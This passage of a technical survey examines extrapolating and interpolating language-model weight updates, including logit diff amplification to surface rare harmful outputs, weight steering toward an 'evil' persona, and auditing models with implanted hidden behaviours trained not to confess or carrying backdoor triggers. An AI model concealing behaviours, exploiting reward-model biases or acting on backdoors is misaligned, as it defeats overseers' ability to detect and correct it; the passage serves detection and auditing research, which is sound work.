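| 5% | 26 | 3.13 | 4.79 | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.59 | 5.82 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 4.37 | 6.08 | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 5.30 | 5.80 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 5.66 | 5.81 | 17.3 | 20.2 |

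The grid continued past the best value in all five searches, so these experiments did find the decline. It came at about α = 1.4 with all the data, but not until around α = 30 with a twentieth of the data.

When extrapolated, the model trained on 20% of the data overtook the fully trained one, but the model trained on 40% gained little. Even slight extrapolation made its answers much longer without a lasting rise in reward. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this model had learned a shortcut from the data, where preferred responses average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. Training on the 20% sample for more epochs, or with a higher learning rate, had a similar effect. It raised the reward at α = 1 but lowered the best reward extrapolation could reach, and answers got longer at small values of α.

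The highest rewards typically came with answers of 500 to 600 tokens, well above the average preferred response in the training data, so even the best extrapolated models overshot on length. The length-controlled gains appear in every model, which is good evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. They don't show that people would prefer the answers, because α was chosen by reward-model score and GPT-4 judged the results. Both the reward model and GPT-4 may give higher scores for other traits that the update amplifies, such as lists or a confident tone.

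The final version of the paper, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presents the method mainly as a way to reduce the training needed. It reports that a DPO model trained for 20% of the steps and then extrapolated outperforms the fully trained one.

### Pairs that failed, and the size of the update

Zheng and colleagues also tried extrapolating with pairs of models other than an SFT checkpoint and its preference-tuned successor. Extrapolating from one SFT model through another with a different base made the output collapse. Extrapolation brought no improvement with two separately trained SFT models that shared a base, or with two versions of Gemma after RLHF. In these pairs, the second model was not trained from the first, so the difference between their weights is not the update from any training stage.

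The line from the Mistral base model to its SFT version represents a real training stage, and extrapolating beyond the SFT version lowered the reward. Zheng and colleagues think this is because SFT doesn't optimise for human preference. That explanation fits, but their experiment measured only preference, so it doesn't show whether the skills SFT does teach, such as following the format of an instruction, would have kept improving past α = 1.

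The size of the SFT update may also have contributed. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) reports that the updates from OLMo 3's SFT stages are about 15% as long as the model's full weight vector, while released DPO updates are between 0.01% and 0.1% as long. Setting α to 1.5 therefore moves the weights by a further 7 or 8% of their length for SFT and at most 0.05% for DPO. However, DPO updates had more effect for the same distance moved. They changed the models' output probabilities 378 to 22,570 times as much as random changes did, compared with about 5 times for SFT. The same α can thus be a much stronger intervention for one stage than for another.

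Extrapolation can also amplify a stage's unwanted effects, which differ between stages. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with SFT and, separately, with RLVR, starting from the same base. SFT raised mathematics scores by 9.8 points but lowered the average of seven other benchmarks by 4.5. RLVR raised mathematics scores by 6.5 points and left the other benchmarks almost unchanged. If both updates scaled linearly, extrapolating to α = 1.5 would lower the SFT model's average on the other benchmarks by about 2 more points and leave the RLVR model's almost unchanged.

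### Amplifying the difference between outputs

The same extrapolation is possible with outputs. In 2025, Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath proposed this as a way to find rare harmful behaviours, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. At each token, they run the models before and after a stage and sample from

logits_after + a(logits_after − logits_before)

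This is the mixture of outputs with coefficient λ = 1 + a. Both models then receive the chosen token, and the calculation repeats for the next one.

Goodfire's main test concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly flawed data, such as insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated situations. Researchers usually study it with data that are flawed throughout, but Goodfire mixed bad medical advice into good advice in various proportions and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on each mixture. They then asked each model an unrelated question, in which a user has had enough of their husband and asks what to do, and used another language model to count the harmful answers. With 5% bad advice, 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 when the fine-tuning was amplified to λ = 1.3. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common.

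In a second test, they compared OLMo 2 1B before and after RLVR on a request to say something harmful about a birthday party. Before RLVR, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts. After RLVR, it complied in 1 of 100. When only 5% of the RLVR run was complete, the model still always refused under ordinary sampling, but it complied in 1 of 25 attempts at λ = 21. The third test used a backdoored model, trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 responses under ordinary sampling and 1 of 50 at λ = 2.

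Some of the answers counted as harmful are mild. One published reply about the husband advises building a friendship with him before leaving. When the true rate is 1 in 10,000, even a few mistakes by the judge could make up much of the measured rate. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a section on this kind of amplification.

### Cause or slight increase

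A high amplified rate shows that the stage pushed the model towards the behaviour, but the rate alone doesn't reveal how hard. Suppose that the behaviour depends on a single choice between two tokens, so that its log-odds L change linearly with λ. The stage's own contribution is then

L(1) − L(0) = [L(λ) − L(1)] / (λ − 1)

The next two cases have nearly the same amplified rate:

| Rate before the stage | Rate after the stage | λ | Amplified rate |
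| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 9.3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 9.1% |

The first stage doubled the odds of something the model already did occasionally, and the second raised them a thousandfold. If a stage raised the odds by only 40%, extrapolating to λ = 21, the value in the OLMo test, would multiply them by a further 1.4²⁰, or about 840.

In the medical test, going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30 with λ = 1.3 would mean, by the formula, that fine-tuning had raised the log-odds of a harmful reply by 19.5, multiplying the odds by about 300 million. That seems implausible, but a harmful reply takes many tokens and their shifts add up, so about half a unit at each of 40 tokens would be enough.

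In the medical and OLMo tests, Goodfire sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. A token outside that group never appears, however many samples the researchers take. A small increase in its probability can bring it into the group and make a behaviour seem entirely new. Fifty thousand refusals therefore don't prove that the earlier OLMo model gave compliance no probability.

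The evidence that RLVR made OLMo more compliant comes from comparing the two checkpoints without amplification, under the same settings. Amplification gave an early warning of the change, which the rest of the run confirmed. If a behaviour appears only under amplification, researchers would need to compute the log-probability of the same harmful responses under both models, without cutting off unlikely tokens. They could also use the earlier control, an equally large update from unrelated data. Goodfire present amplification as a tool for detecting behaviours and warn that it overestimates how common they are.

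The value of λ is also hard to compare between studies. Goodfire recommend adjusting it to the size of the logit difference, since too much amplification makes the text incoherent. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the same λ shifts the logits by different amounts for different fine-tunes, and measures the distance by KL divergence instead. It extrapolates in the opposite direction, with λ below 0, to bring out failures that fine-tuning had suppressed.

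### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

Amplifying a whole update also amplifies everything else that training changed, including the style and length of the answers. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2026) reduces this problem with a second fine-tune. The method, contrastive weight steering, trains one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another copy to show its opposite. If the two updates share a part c, then

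Δ₊ = c + s₊ and Δ₋ = c + s₋, so Δ₊ − Δ₋ = s₊ − s₋

The shared part cancels. What remains is a direction w that researchers can add to the weights in any amount, or subtract.

To make the training data, Fierro and Roger used a system prompt to elicit the trait or its opposite from a model, then removed that prompt before fine-tuning. Both copies therefore learn to answer similar questions in a similar format, and c should contain most of this shared learning. But if the sycophantic answers are longer than the others, the difference in length stays in w. As with *Reasoning Vectors*, most of the effect may come from the update that the subtraction reverses.

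They compared weight steering with activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal values as it runs instead of changing its weights. On sycophancy tests very different from the training questions, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Weight steering did better, particularly at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. It could also reduce sycophancy introduced by a later fine-tune while preserving what else that fine-tune had taught. In one such test, the user suggested answers to arithmetic problems, and these suggestions were always right in the training data and always wrong in the evaluation.

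The misalignment experiments steered models towards an "evil" persona. Activation steering carried over less well than weight steering to multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical actions. When the model reasoned before answering, activation steering also caused more contradictions between the reasoning and the final choice, although results depended heavily on the exact format. Another experiment used a model that had learned to answer every school mathematics question. Weight steering restored its refusals to harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems, but activation steering with the same data did not.

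These results support the idea that a difference between weights can encode a fairly general version of a trait. The comparison covers only one form of activation steering, and the checks for side effects were narrow multiple-choice tests. The direction w comes from fine-tunes that the researchers designed, so successful steering doesn't show that any ordinary training stage moved the model along it.

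They took a step towards that question by measuring the angle between w and the update Δ of another fine-tune, using the cosine similarity

(w·Δ) / (|w| |Δ|)

With few exceptions, updates from data that cause emergent misalignment were more similar to the evil direction than updates from control data. The test does not require finding a prompt on which the model misbehaves, so it might reveal behaviours that evaluations miss. Fierro and Roger call the evidence preliminary.

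The similarity also can't measure how much misalignment a stage caused. To first order, an update Δ changes a behaviour B by ∇B·Δ, and w is not the gradient ∇B, so two updates at the same angle to w could have very different effects. A more direct test would remove the part of Δ that lies along w and measure how much of the misalignment disappears.

### Keeping one direction of an update

A different way to take an update apart needs no extra fine-tuning. In each layer, the update is a matrix, and singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple parts:

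ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction of the layer's input, v, and writes to one direction of its output, u, with strength σ. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) keeps only the first and strongest part of every matrix, to try to expose behaviour that the model was later trained to conceal.

The experiment uses models made for this purpose. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as deferring to users or secret loyalty to a country. They implanted the behaviours through synthetic documents or example conversations, then trained the models not to confess. The full account of the truncation method, *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, describes the test:

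1. Truncate the update and ask the resulting model 15 general questions about any unusual habits.
2. Give the answers to GPT-5, which proposes ten possible hidden behaviours.
3. Count a success if another model judges that one of the ten is correct.

The success rate was 85 to 98% for models trained on synthetic documents and 18 to 38% for those trained on conversations. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Its answers described a harmless tendency to hedge when it had its full update, but a possible tendency to be too agreeable with people who mention certain professional affiliations when the update was truncated.

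The proposed explanation is that the strongest direction encodes the implanted behaviour and the weaker ones encode the training against confession. If so, truncation would separate two successive phases of training without a checkpoint from between them. The method's developers say they have not verified this and know of no strong theoretical reason for it. One reason to doubt it is that singular directions are orthogonal by construction, while the updates from two training phases can overlap, in which case the strongest direction may be a blend of both.

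Dropping parts of an update also makes it weaker, and that alone may undo the training against confession. It would help to scale the whole update down to the length of the truncated one, and to compare the strongest direction with the checkpoint saved before that training began.

A simpler explanation for the failures on models trained with conversations may be that these models rarely confessed to begin with. Before any training against confession, they admitted their behaviour only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the models trained on documents. Even if the effects of that training were removed perfectly, asking the models about their behaviour might reveal little.

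All 56 models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which restricts the update to a few directions per matrix, and each has a single hidden behaviour. Another model was trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models. Keeping one direction revealed none of the biases, while keeping two or three directions revealed three of the biases, with a maximum of ten guesses.

*Watch the Weights* also links the strongest singular directions to newly acquired behaviours, but uses them to monitor a running model. It reports stopping up to 100% of attacks on backdoored models, with a false alarm rate below 1.2%. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also includes an output-based method, which amplifies logit differences much as Goodfire did and performs as well as truncation. This method can work without the base model by comparing the fine-tuned model's outputs with and without a safety prompt,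 but the amplified difference then comes from the prompt and no longer measures what fine-tuning changed.

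## Policies trained from one start on different rewards

The update of a whole stage mixes many changes. Researchers can narrow them down by running the stage twice from the same SFT checkpoint and changing only the reward. If the two reward-specific policies have updates Δ_A and Δ_B, subtracting one policy from the other gives

θ_B − θ_A = (θ_0 + Δ_B) − (θ_0 + Δ_A) = Δ_B − Δ_A

Subtracting one policy's weights from the other's cancels the SFT weights θ_0 and any change that both runs made in the same way, as in contrastive weight steering. The remaining difference comes from the rewards, apart from chance variation between the runs. It includes indirect effects, because each reward changes the answers a policy writes, and the policy then learns from those answers.

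The line between the two policies shows how one choice within the RL stage affected a behaviour, whereas the line across a stage shows what the whole stage contributed.

### Rewards that ignore large inputs

*Correctness vs Efficiency*, from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, applies this design to competitive programming. The problems ask for a program that gives the right output for every allowed input, within limits on time and memory. A brute-force program, which tries every possibility, often passes the tests with small inputs and runs out of time on the large ones. The researchers used this to build a series of rewards:

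R_k = 1 if the program passes every test with an input shorter than 10^k characters, and 0 otherwise

Each setting had six policies, one trained for each k from 2 to 6 and one trained with all tests counting. All six training runs started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same problems and training settings. At k = 2, a slow program can easily earn the full reward.

The main model has 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained it in three settings: reasoning and then answering, calling a Python tool between steps of reasoning, and working in a terminal with access to files. For tool use, they first had to build a suitable starting checkpoint through rounds of RL and SFT. Since every tool-use policy starts from that checkpoint, the effect of this earlier training cancels in the subtraction. They also trained a 7B model, for reasoning only.

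They evaluated all policies on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with every test counting. The tests run from the smallest input to the largest and stop at the first failure, which puts each program into one category:

| Category | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | Passes every test |
| Resource-limit failure | Exceeds the time or memory limit after passing the earlier tests |
| Correctness failure | Gives a wrong answer or crashes within the limits |
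| Format error | Contains no readable program |

A program that earns the strictest reward also earns all the looser ones. In principle, then, a policy trained on all tests could match the others on correctness and simply write faster programs. On hard problems this didn't happen. The table compares 32B policies in the reasoning-only setting after 6,000 steps, as means and standard deviations over three runs:

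| | Reward counts inputs under 10³ | Reward counts all tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resource-limit failures, hard problems, in % | 17.3 ± 1.3 | 8.7 ± 0.9 |
| Correctness failures, hard problems, in % | 37.5 ± 0.7 | 49.0 ± 3.3 |
| Success rate, all problems, in % | 61.7 ± 0.5 | 61.6 ± 0.2 |

The strict reward halved the share of programs that were too slow, but more programs were wrong. Changing the reward often replaced one kind of failure with the other on the same problem. In one comparison, 43.7% of the resource-limit failures under the loosest reward became correctness failures under the strictest.

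Two sample problems show how this can happen. The first is to find where a set of bars comes to rest after falling through a grid. Both policies began with the same fast but incorrect method. The loosely trained policy switched to a slow step-by-step simulation and solved the problem in all five attempts, while the strictly trained policy kept adjusting the fast method and failed every time. The second problem is to find the largest palindrome of a given length that is divisible by a given digit. Both policies started with brute force and found it too slow. The strictly trained policy switched to a better algorithm and succeeded in one of five attempts, while the loosely trained policy submitted the slow program and never succeeded. The researchers picked these problems because the policies differed on them, so the results illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it.

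The trade-off appears on problems near the limit of what a model can solve, which are the hard problems for the 32B model and the medium ones for the 7B model.

### Slow programs that are also wrong

A program that runs out of time may also contain a bug that the time limit hides. A strict reward might therefore expose such bugs without making any correct program faster. To check this, the researchers reran every resource-limit failure with 100 times the time limit. When that was inconclusive, they had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether the program was logically correct, took a majority vote over several answers and reviewed disagreements by hand.

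This moved between 5% and 32% of the resource-limit failures into the correctness category, depending on the setting and the reward. The number of programs that were slow but apparently correct still fell sharply as the reward became stricter:

| Setting | Loosest reward: resource-limit failures | Loosest reward: after relabelling | Strictest reward: resource-limit failures | Strictest reward: after relabelling |
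| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning only | 153 | 126 | 104 | 83 |
| Python tool | 140 | 133 | 89 | 69 |
| Terminal | 139 | 111 | 69 | 47 |

Hidden bugs therefore can't explain the trade-off between the trained policies. The relabelling didn't cover the models built by weight arithmetic, so their failure rates depend on the original labels.

### Between the loose and the strict policy

Let s be the strict share, with s = 0 for the policy trained on the smallest tests and s = 1 for the policy trained on all tests. (The paper calls it α.) The interpolated model is

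θ(s) = θ_0 + (1 − s)Δ_loose + sΔ_strict

As s rises from 0 to 1, correctness failures gradually replace resource-limit failures on hard problems, while the solve rate stays nearly flat. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found a sudden switch between the Qwen models.

Most interpolation studies can compare their intermediate models only with the two endpoints. Here the researchers had also trained policies at intermediate strictness. When they plotted resource-limit failures against correctness failures, the interpolated models fell on the same curve as those policies. Interpolating between the models from two training runs thus reproduced a trade-off that otherwise took six runs to trace.

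This is the most important check in the experiment because it compares constructed models with models that training produced. It is weaker than it looks because the four categories add up to 100%. If the solve rate and the format errors stay constant, the two remaining failure rates have a constant sum, so every model must fall on the same line in the plot, whatever its programs are like. The real findings are that the solve rate doesn't drop between the two policies and that the mix of failures changes smoothly.

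The paper also doesn't match particular values of s to particular values of k. To show that the model at s = 0.5 resembles the policy trained with, say, k = 4, researchers would need to find that the two solve the same problems, fail the others in the same way and write programs with similar running times.

### Beyond the strict policy

The researchers continued the line in both directions, from s = −2 to s = 3. At s = 2, the model is

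θ_0 − Δ_loose + 2Δ_strict

which applies the strict update twice and reverses the loose one. For the 32B model with the Python tool, the solve rate on hard problems stayed nearly flat from s = −0.5 to s = 1.5. Over that range, resource-limit failures kept falling and correctness failures kept rising, past the rates of both trained policies. Further out, the trend continued, but format errors rose steeply, mostly because the model ran out of tokens before finishing its answer.

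The stable range depended on the setting. The terminal setting gave the cleanest continuation, while the reasoning-only setting gave more scattered results and broke down earlier. The range was narrower still at 7B, particularly on the loose side, where format errors dominated below s = −1.

The running times of correct programs are separate evidence that moving along the line makes programs more efficient. The researchers compared the strict policy with the model at s = 2 on the 141 medium and hard problems that both solved, using the five largest tests for each. The extrapolated model's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). Where the strict policy's program took more than a second, the extrapolated model's program was faster on 71% of problems and 1.30 times as fast on average. A language model compared the pairs of programs with a clear speed-up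 and attributed 47.9% of the improvements to a better algorithm or data structure, and 32.7% to faster input and output or similar changes.

These figures don't depend on how anyone labels failures, and the strict reward never scored the faster of two passing programs higher. But the comparison leaves out the problems that only one model solved, and s = 2 lies outside the range where the solve rate was flat. The comparison also doesn't show that extrapolation is the best way to get faster programs. Training another policy with a tighter time limit would test that.

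A second pair of policies gave a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one 7B policy to succeed on a single attempt and another to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Interpolating between them traced a smooth curve between success on one attempt and success within 100 attempts, but extrapolating to s = −0.5 and s = 1.5 made both measures worse. The comparison is less controlled because the policies differed in training stage as well as objective. Still, smooth interpolation between two policies does not guarantee that extrapolating beyond them will be useful.

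### What a flat solve rate hides

The solve rate is nearly flat along the line, but which problems the models solve changes substantially. Of the 123 hard problems, the models solved 24.4% at every value of s, 28.5% at none, and the other 47.2% at only some values.

Some of that turnover is due to chance. The researchers sampled ten programs per problem. If one correct program is enough to count a problem as solved, a model that writes a correct program 10% of the time will solve the problem in 65% of tests, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Two tests of that model would disagree about the problem 45% of the time. If many values of s were tested, nearly every problem of this kind would fall in the group solved on part of the line, even if the model never changed.

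Comparing models at different distances gives better evidence. Neighbouring models shared more than 80% of the problems that either solved, and the overlap fell steadily to about 55% at the extremes. Chance alone would produce the same overlap at every distance. The lower solve rate at the far ends must explain part of the decline, but overlap also fell steadily where the solve rate was flat, which suggests that the models become good at different problems.

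The best single model solved 66 of the 123 problems. A pool of interpolated models covered 79, and adding extrapolated models raised this to 88. Each extra model brought ten more attempts, which inflates the gain. When both had 250 attempts in total, the best pool of five models beat the best single model by only 3.3%, and the researchers chose that pool on the same problems. On newer problems, the pool they had chosen helped only with large numbers of attempts and submissions.

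Huang and Cai's results suggested that an average sycophancy score could hide the same kind of change. The code experiment shows this happening along a line in weight space, where researchers can vary the coefficient in small steps.

### Where the difference sits in the network

The difference between the loose and strict policies has almost the same squared length in each of layers 2 to 63, out of 64 layers numbered from 0. Within a layer, it is spread over many directions, and the ten strongest singular directions hold only 10 to 19% of the squared change. Keeping a single direction per matrix, as in the auditing experiments with LoRA models, would discard nearly all of this difference.

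The behaviour is much more localised. Swapping the first or last quarter of the network's layers between the two policies hardly changed the number of programs that ran out of time. Swapping the middle half reproduced the full shift, and layers 24 to 31 accounted for about half of it. So the size of a layer's weight change was a poor predictor of its effect on this behaviour. All the models with swapped layers still worked, with success rates on hard problems between 32.8% and 37.4%.

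This result is cleaner than the one Wu and colleagues got from stitching two Qwen models, probably in part because the policies share a start and their rewards differ only slightly. The earlier warning about dividing credit among layers still applies.

### When the line between two policies fails

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* describes the contrary case. Its model generates the movements of another car to test self-driving software. A useful test should be adversarial, meaning it leads to a collision or near miss, but also realistic. The researchers fine-tuned two policies from one pre-trained model with a variant of DPO. One policy's reward weighted adversariality at 0.9 and realism at 0.1, and the other's reversed those weights. Both policies learned to prefer any path that obeys the map over any path that doesn't.

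Interpolation worked well. With the adversarial weight set to 0, 0.5 and 1, the generated car hit a vehicle replaying its recorded path in 16%, 50% and 76% of scenarios. The penalty for unnatural driving behaviour was 0.33, 0.48 and 1.43. The middle setting produced 57% of the full increase in collisions but only 14% of the full increase in the penalty. These results don't isolate the effect of interpolating the model weights, though, because the system also uses the user's preference to choose among the paths the model proposes.

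The algebra suggests why extrapolating this line soon failed, while adding multiples of the separate updates did not. Let c be what both policies learned, such as staying on the road, and let a and r be what only the adversarial and only the realistic policy learned. Then Δ_adv = c + a and Δ_real = c + r. Going as far past the adversarial policy as the distance between the two gives

θ_0 − Δ_real + 2Δ_adv = θ_0 + c − r + 2a

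while applying the adversarial update twice gives

θ_0 + 2Δ_adv = θ_0 + 2c + 2a

Extrapolating along the direct line reverses what the realistic policy learned. Doubling the adversarial update leaves r out and also strengthens the shared part, which includes obeying the map. Adding multiples of the preference updates could reportedly produce higher adversarial reward and lower realism penalties than any interpolated model.

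The stable method is worse for attributing a behaviour to a reward. It amplifies c along with a, so an increase in collisions might come from changes that both rewards produced. Subtracting the two policies removes c but also reverses r. To find out which part matters, researchers would need to vary the coefficients of Δ_adv and Δ_real separately and measure the behaviour for each combination.

The same algebra applies to the code policies, but they stayed stable up to s = 1.5. One likely reason is that their rewards score most programs similarly, so reversing the loose update undoes little useful training. The driving rewards, by contrast, favor nearly opposite behavior.

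### Merged weights against a mixed reward

The usual purpose of reward-specific policies is to serve people who want different trade-offs. A developer can train a new policy for every trade-off, using the reward (1 − μ)R_1 + μR_2 with a different μ each time. Rewarded soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, requires only one policy per reward and averages their weights with a coefficient λ:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_1 + λθ_2

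It relies on two assumptions. The first is that for each reward, the merged model scores at least as well as the weighted average of the separate policies' scores. This extends linear connection from a single loss to several rewards. The second is that the merged models are Pareto-optimal, so no policy obtainable by the same training could do better on one reward without doing worse on another.

Rame and colleagues tested this on an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B. For news summaries, one reward model favoured completeness and the other factual accuracy. They trained a separate policy on each reward with RL, using LoRA, and compared merges of the two with policies trained on mixed rewards. The merged models' scores formed a curve above the straight line between the two policies' scores, as the first assumption requires. The curve also passed through the point reached by training on an equal mix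 of the two rewards.

To compare whole curves, they measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better:

| Task | Merged weights | Training on mixed rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Mixed-reward training was better on news, and merging was very slightly better on Reddit posts. Merging also gave useful trade-offs among four reward models for an assistant and among five quality measures for image captions.

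In a similar comparison in the code experiment, some policies were trained with partial credit. They received a sixth of a point for each threshold passed, which is the same as averaging the six rewards. These policies ended up on the same trade-off curve as policies trained at intermediate strictness and policies made by averaging weights.

Matching curves still don't show that λ = μ, or that merging and mixed training produce the same policy at any point. The theory helps here. Suppose that each reward falls off quadratically around its own best weights:

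R_i(θ) = C_i − ½η_i|θ − θ_i|²

Setting the gradient of the mixed reward to zero gives

(1 − μ)η_1(θ − θ_1) + μη_2(θ − θ_2) = 0

The best weights then lie exactly on the line between the two policies, at

λ = μη_2 / [(1 − μ)η_1 + μη_2]

If the rewards have the same curvature, λ = μ. If the second reward is four times as sharply curved, an equal mix of rewards requires λ = 0.8. So even when merging works perfectly, an equal merge of the two policies need not be the best policy for an equal mix of their rewards.

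Under this model, if each policy is at the optimum for its own reward, extrapolating past it lowers that reward. Other behaviours can keep increasing. In the code experiment, for example, correct programs kept getting faster, though the solve rate eventually fell. The driving policies were trained on mixed rewards, so their optima lie between those of the pure preferences. With equal curvature, the optimum for a purely adversarial preference is at λ = 1.125, and going further lowers the adversarial reward too.

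Rame and colleagues prove that their assumptions hold approximately for quadratic rewards whose curvatures follow the same directions. Approximately can still leave a noticeable gap. Take two weights, x and y, and suppose the rewards impose these penalties:

- Reward 1: 2x² + ½y², which is lowest at (0, 0)
- Reward 2: ½(x − 1)² + 2(y − 1)², which is lowest at (1, 1)

| Weights | Penalty under reward 1 | Penalty under reward 2 | Average |
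| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy 1: (0, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Policy 2: (1, 1) | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Average of the two: (0.5, 0.5) | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Best for the equal mix: (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The merged model beats the average of the policies' scores on both rewards, so the first assumption holds. The second fails, because the best weights are off the line between the policies' weights and have lower penalties on both rewards. So a curve that bows above the straight line between the policies' scores is good evidence that merging does no harm, but it doesn't show that merging matches the best policy that training could find.

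### The case for mixing outputs

Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that merging weights can fall short of the best policy for a combination of rewards. They combine the models' next-token predictions instead. The earlier derivation showed that, with a KL penalty, the optimum for two rewards is a sum in log-probabilities, and it did not involve weights.

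Averaging two policies' weights can give a different result from averaging their outputs. In a toy network whose output is the product of two weights, the weights (1, 4) and (4, 1) both give 4. Two policies with these weights would behave identically, and any average of their outputs would also be 4. But averaging their weights gives (2.5, 2.5), which produces 6.25. Training both policies from the same start makes such cases less likely, because two short updates can't move the weights far apart, but it doesn't rule them out.

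In one experiment with three equally weighted objectives, Shi and colleagues report that mixing predictions gave a 12.8% higher overall reward than merging parameters. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found on the line from SFT to DPO.

The driving study found the opposite, with merged weights giving more realistic scenarios at any given level of adversariality. But its version of output mixing was at a disadvantage because it discarded whatever fine-tuning had taught the two policies about drawing paths. The researchers adapted the method of Shi and colleagues by averaging the two policies' scores for possible destinations, then used the original pre-trained model to draw the path to the chosen one. They also averaged the paths themselves, but if one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average path can hit the obstacle.

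The driving study also gives a formula for when merged weights should win. If the loss L is half the squared distance from an ideal path, merging weights instead of averaging paths changes the expected loss by approximately

½λ(1 − λ)[D − L″]

where D is the average squared distance between the two policies' paths and L″ is the curvature of the merged model's loss along the line. Merging is better only if L″ is greater than D. In the tangent regime, the two are equal and the methods give the same result. The researchers support their preference for merging with reward curves that bow above the straight line. Averaging paths would produce a bow too, so to support the claim the bow has to be larger than the one that averaging produces.

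### Averaging that keeps the length of the update

WARP, the method that interpolates between a merged policy and its SFT model, merges policies trained on the same reward. The runs share their start and differ only through chance, for example in the order of the prompts. Its merging step uses spherical interpolation, which for two updates at an angle Ω gives

θ = θ_0 + [sin((1 − λ)Ω)/sin Ω] Δ_1 + [sin(λΩ)/sin Ω] Δ_2

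WARP applies the formula to each layer separately, since the angle between updates varies by layer. It uses spherical interpolation because this preserves the updates' length, whereas plain averaging shortens them. If two updates of equal length are at right angles, their average is only 71% as long as either, and with five such updates the average is 45% as long.

When two updates are at a right angle and λ = 0.5, spherical interpolation multiplies each by 0.71, while plain averaging multiplies each by 0.5. The spherical average is therefore the same as the plain average extrapolated to α = 1.41, where α = 1 is the full averaged update. In WARP, spherical interpolation earned more reward than plain averaging, at slightly higher KL divergence from the SFT model. A larger update would be expected to have both effects. Comparing the spherical average with a plain average scaled to the same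 length in each layer would show whether the spherical method has any other advantage.

Merging repeated runs is also useful for measurement. Each run's update is the sum of a part common to all runs and a part due to chance. If the chance parts are independent, averaging five runs leaves the common part unchanged and shrinks the chance part to about 45% of its length. Subtracting an average of several strict policies from an average of several loose ones would therefore give a better estimate of the reward's effect than subtracting a single pair. Plain averaging is better here than spherical interpolation, which would scale up the common part by an amount that depends on the noise.

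### Why RL updates may interfere less than SFT updates

Policies trained by RL should often be easier to merge than models trained by SFT, partly because their updates can be much shorter, as in the pair that Yuan and colleagues trained. The interaction term depends on the product of the two updates' lengths, so if the slope and curvature stay the same, shortening both updates reduces their interaction more than their separate effects.

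They may not stay the same. The DPO updates that Shiromani measured had large effects for their length. A short RL update could likewise interact strongly if the network is unusually sensitive along the update's direction.

The difference in length may also come from the settings developers choose. For the 7B model in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, SFT ran for 24,829 steps and RL for 6,000, and the learning rate was about 60 times as high during SFT. With the kind of optimiser used there, the learning rate largely determines how far the weights move in a step. SFT with a lower learning rate might therefore have much of RL's apparent advantage, although it might also learn less.

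One reason that doesn't depend on length is the source of the training responses. SFT pushes the model towards responses that someone else wrote, which can differ from its own in wording, format and reasoning style. RL mostly changes the probabilities of responses that the model already produces. If RL doesn't change the model's answers to unrelated prompts, two RL updates will come close to the condition that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call disentanglement. Xu and colleagues' finding that their RLVR update had smaller side effects than their SFT update is some evidence for this.

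That evidence concerns the side effects of single updates. Two updates may still combine badly on a task even if each has only small side effects on it. The argument is also weaker for policies trained on different rewards that score the same responses. Rewards for completeness and factual accuracy both affect how a model writes the same news summary, so their updates can't act on separate inputs, regardless of how they were learned.

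For a fair comparison, researchers would train two SFT models and two RL policies from one checkpoint on the same pair of tasks. They would scale the four updates so that each produced the same gain on its own task, then merge each pair and measure the interaction. Without the scaling, the RL updates might appear to interfere less only because they had changed the model less.

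## Whether training itself follows a straight line

The toy network showed that a half-trained model need not resemble the model with half the update. But if training stays close to the straight line, every intermediate model resembles the interpolated model at some α, and researchers can test interpolated models in place of checkpoints the developers never published.

Write θ_t for the weights after t training steps. Training stays on the line if

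θ_t = θ_before + s(t)Δ

for some function s that rises from 0 to 1. The weights then always move in the same direction, but their speed can vary. If training covers most of the distance in the first tenth of the steps, the checkpoint from halfway through is close to α = 1, and it is still a point on the line. Constant speed matters only for working out which α belongs to which step. Most published measurements mix direction and speed.

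### Fitting a line to every weight

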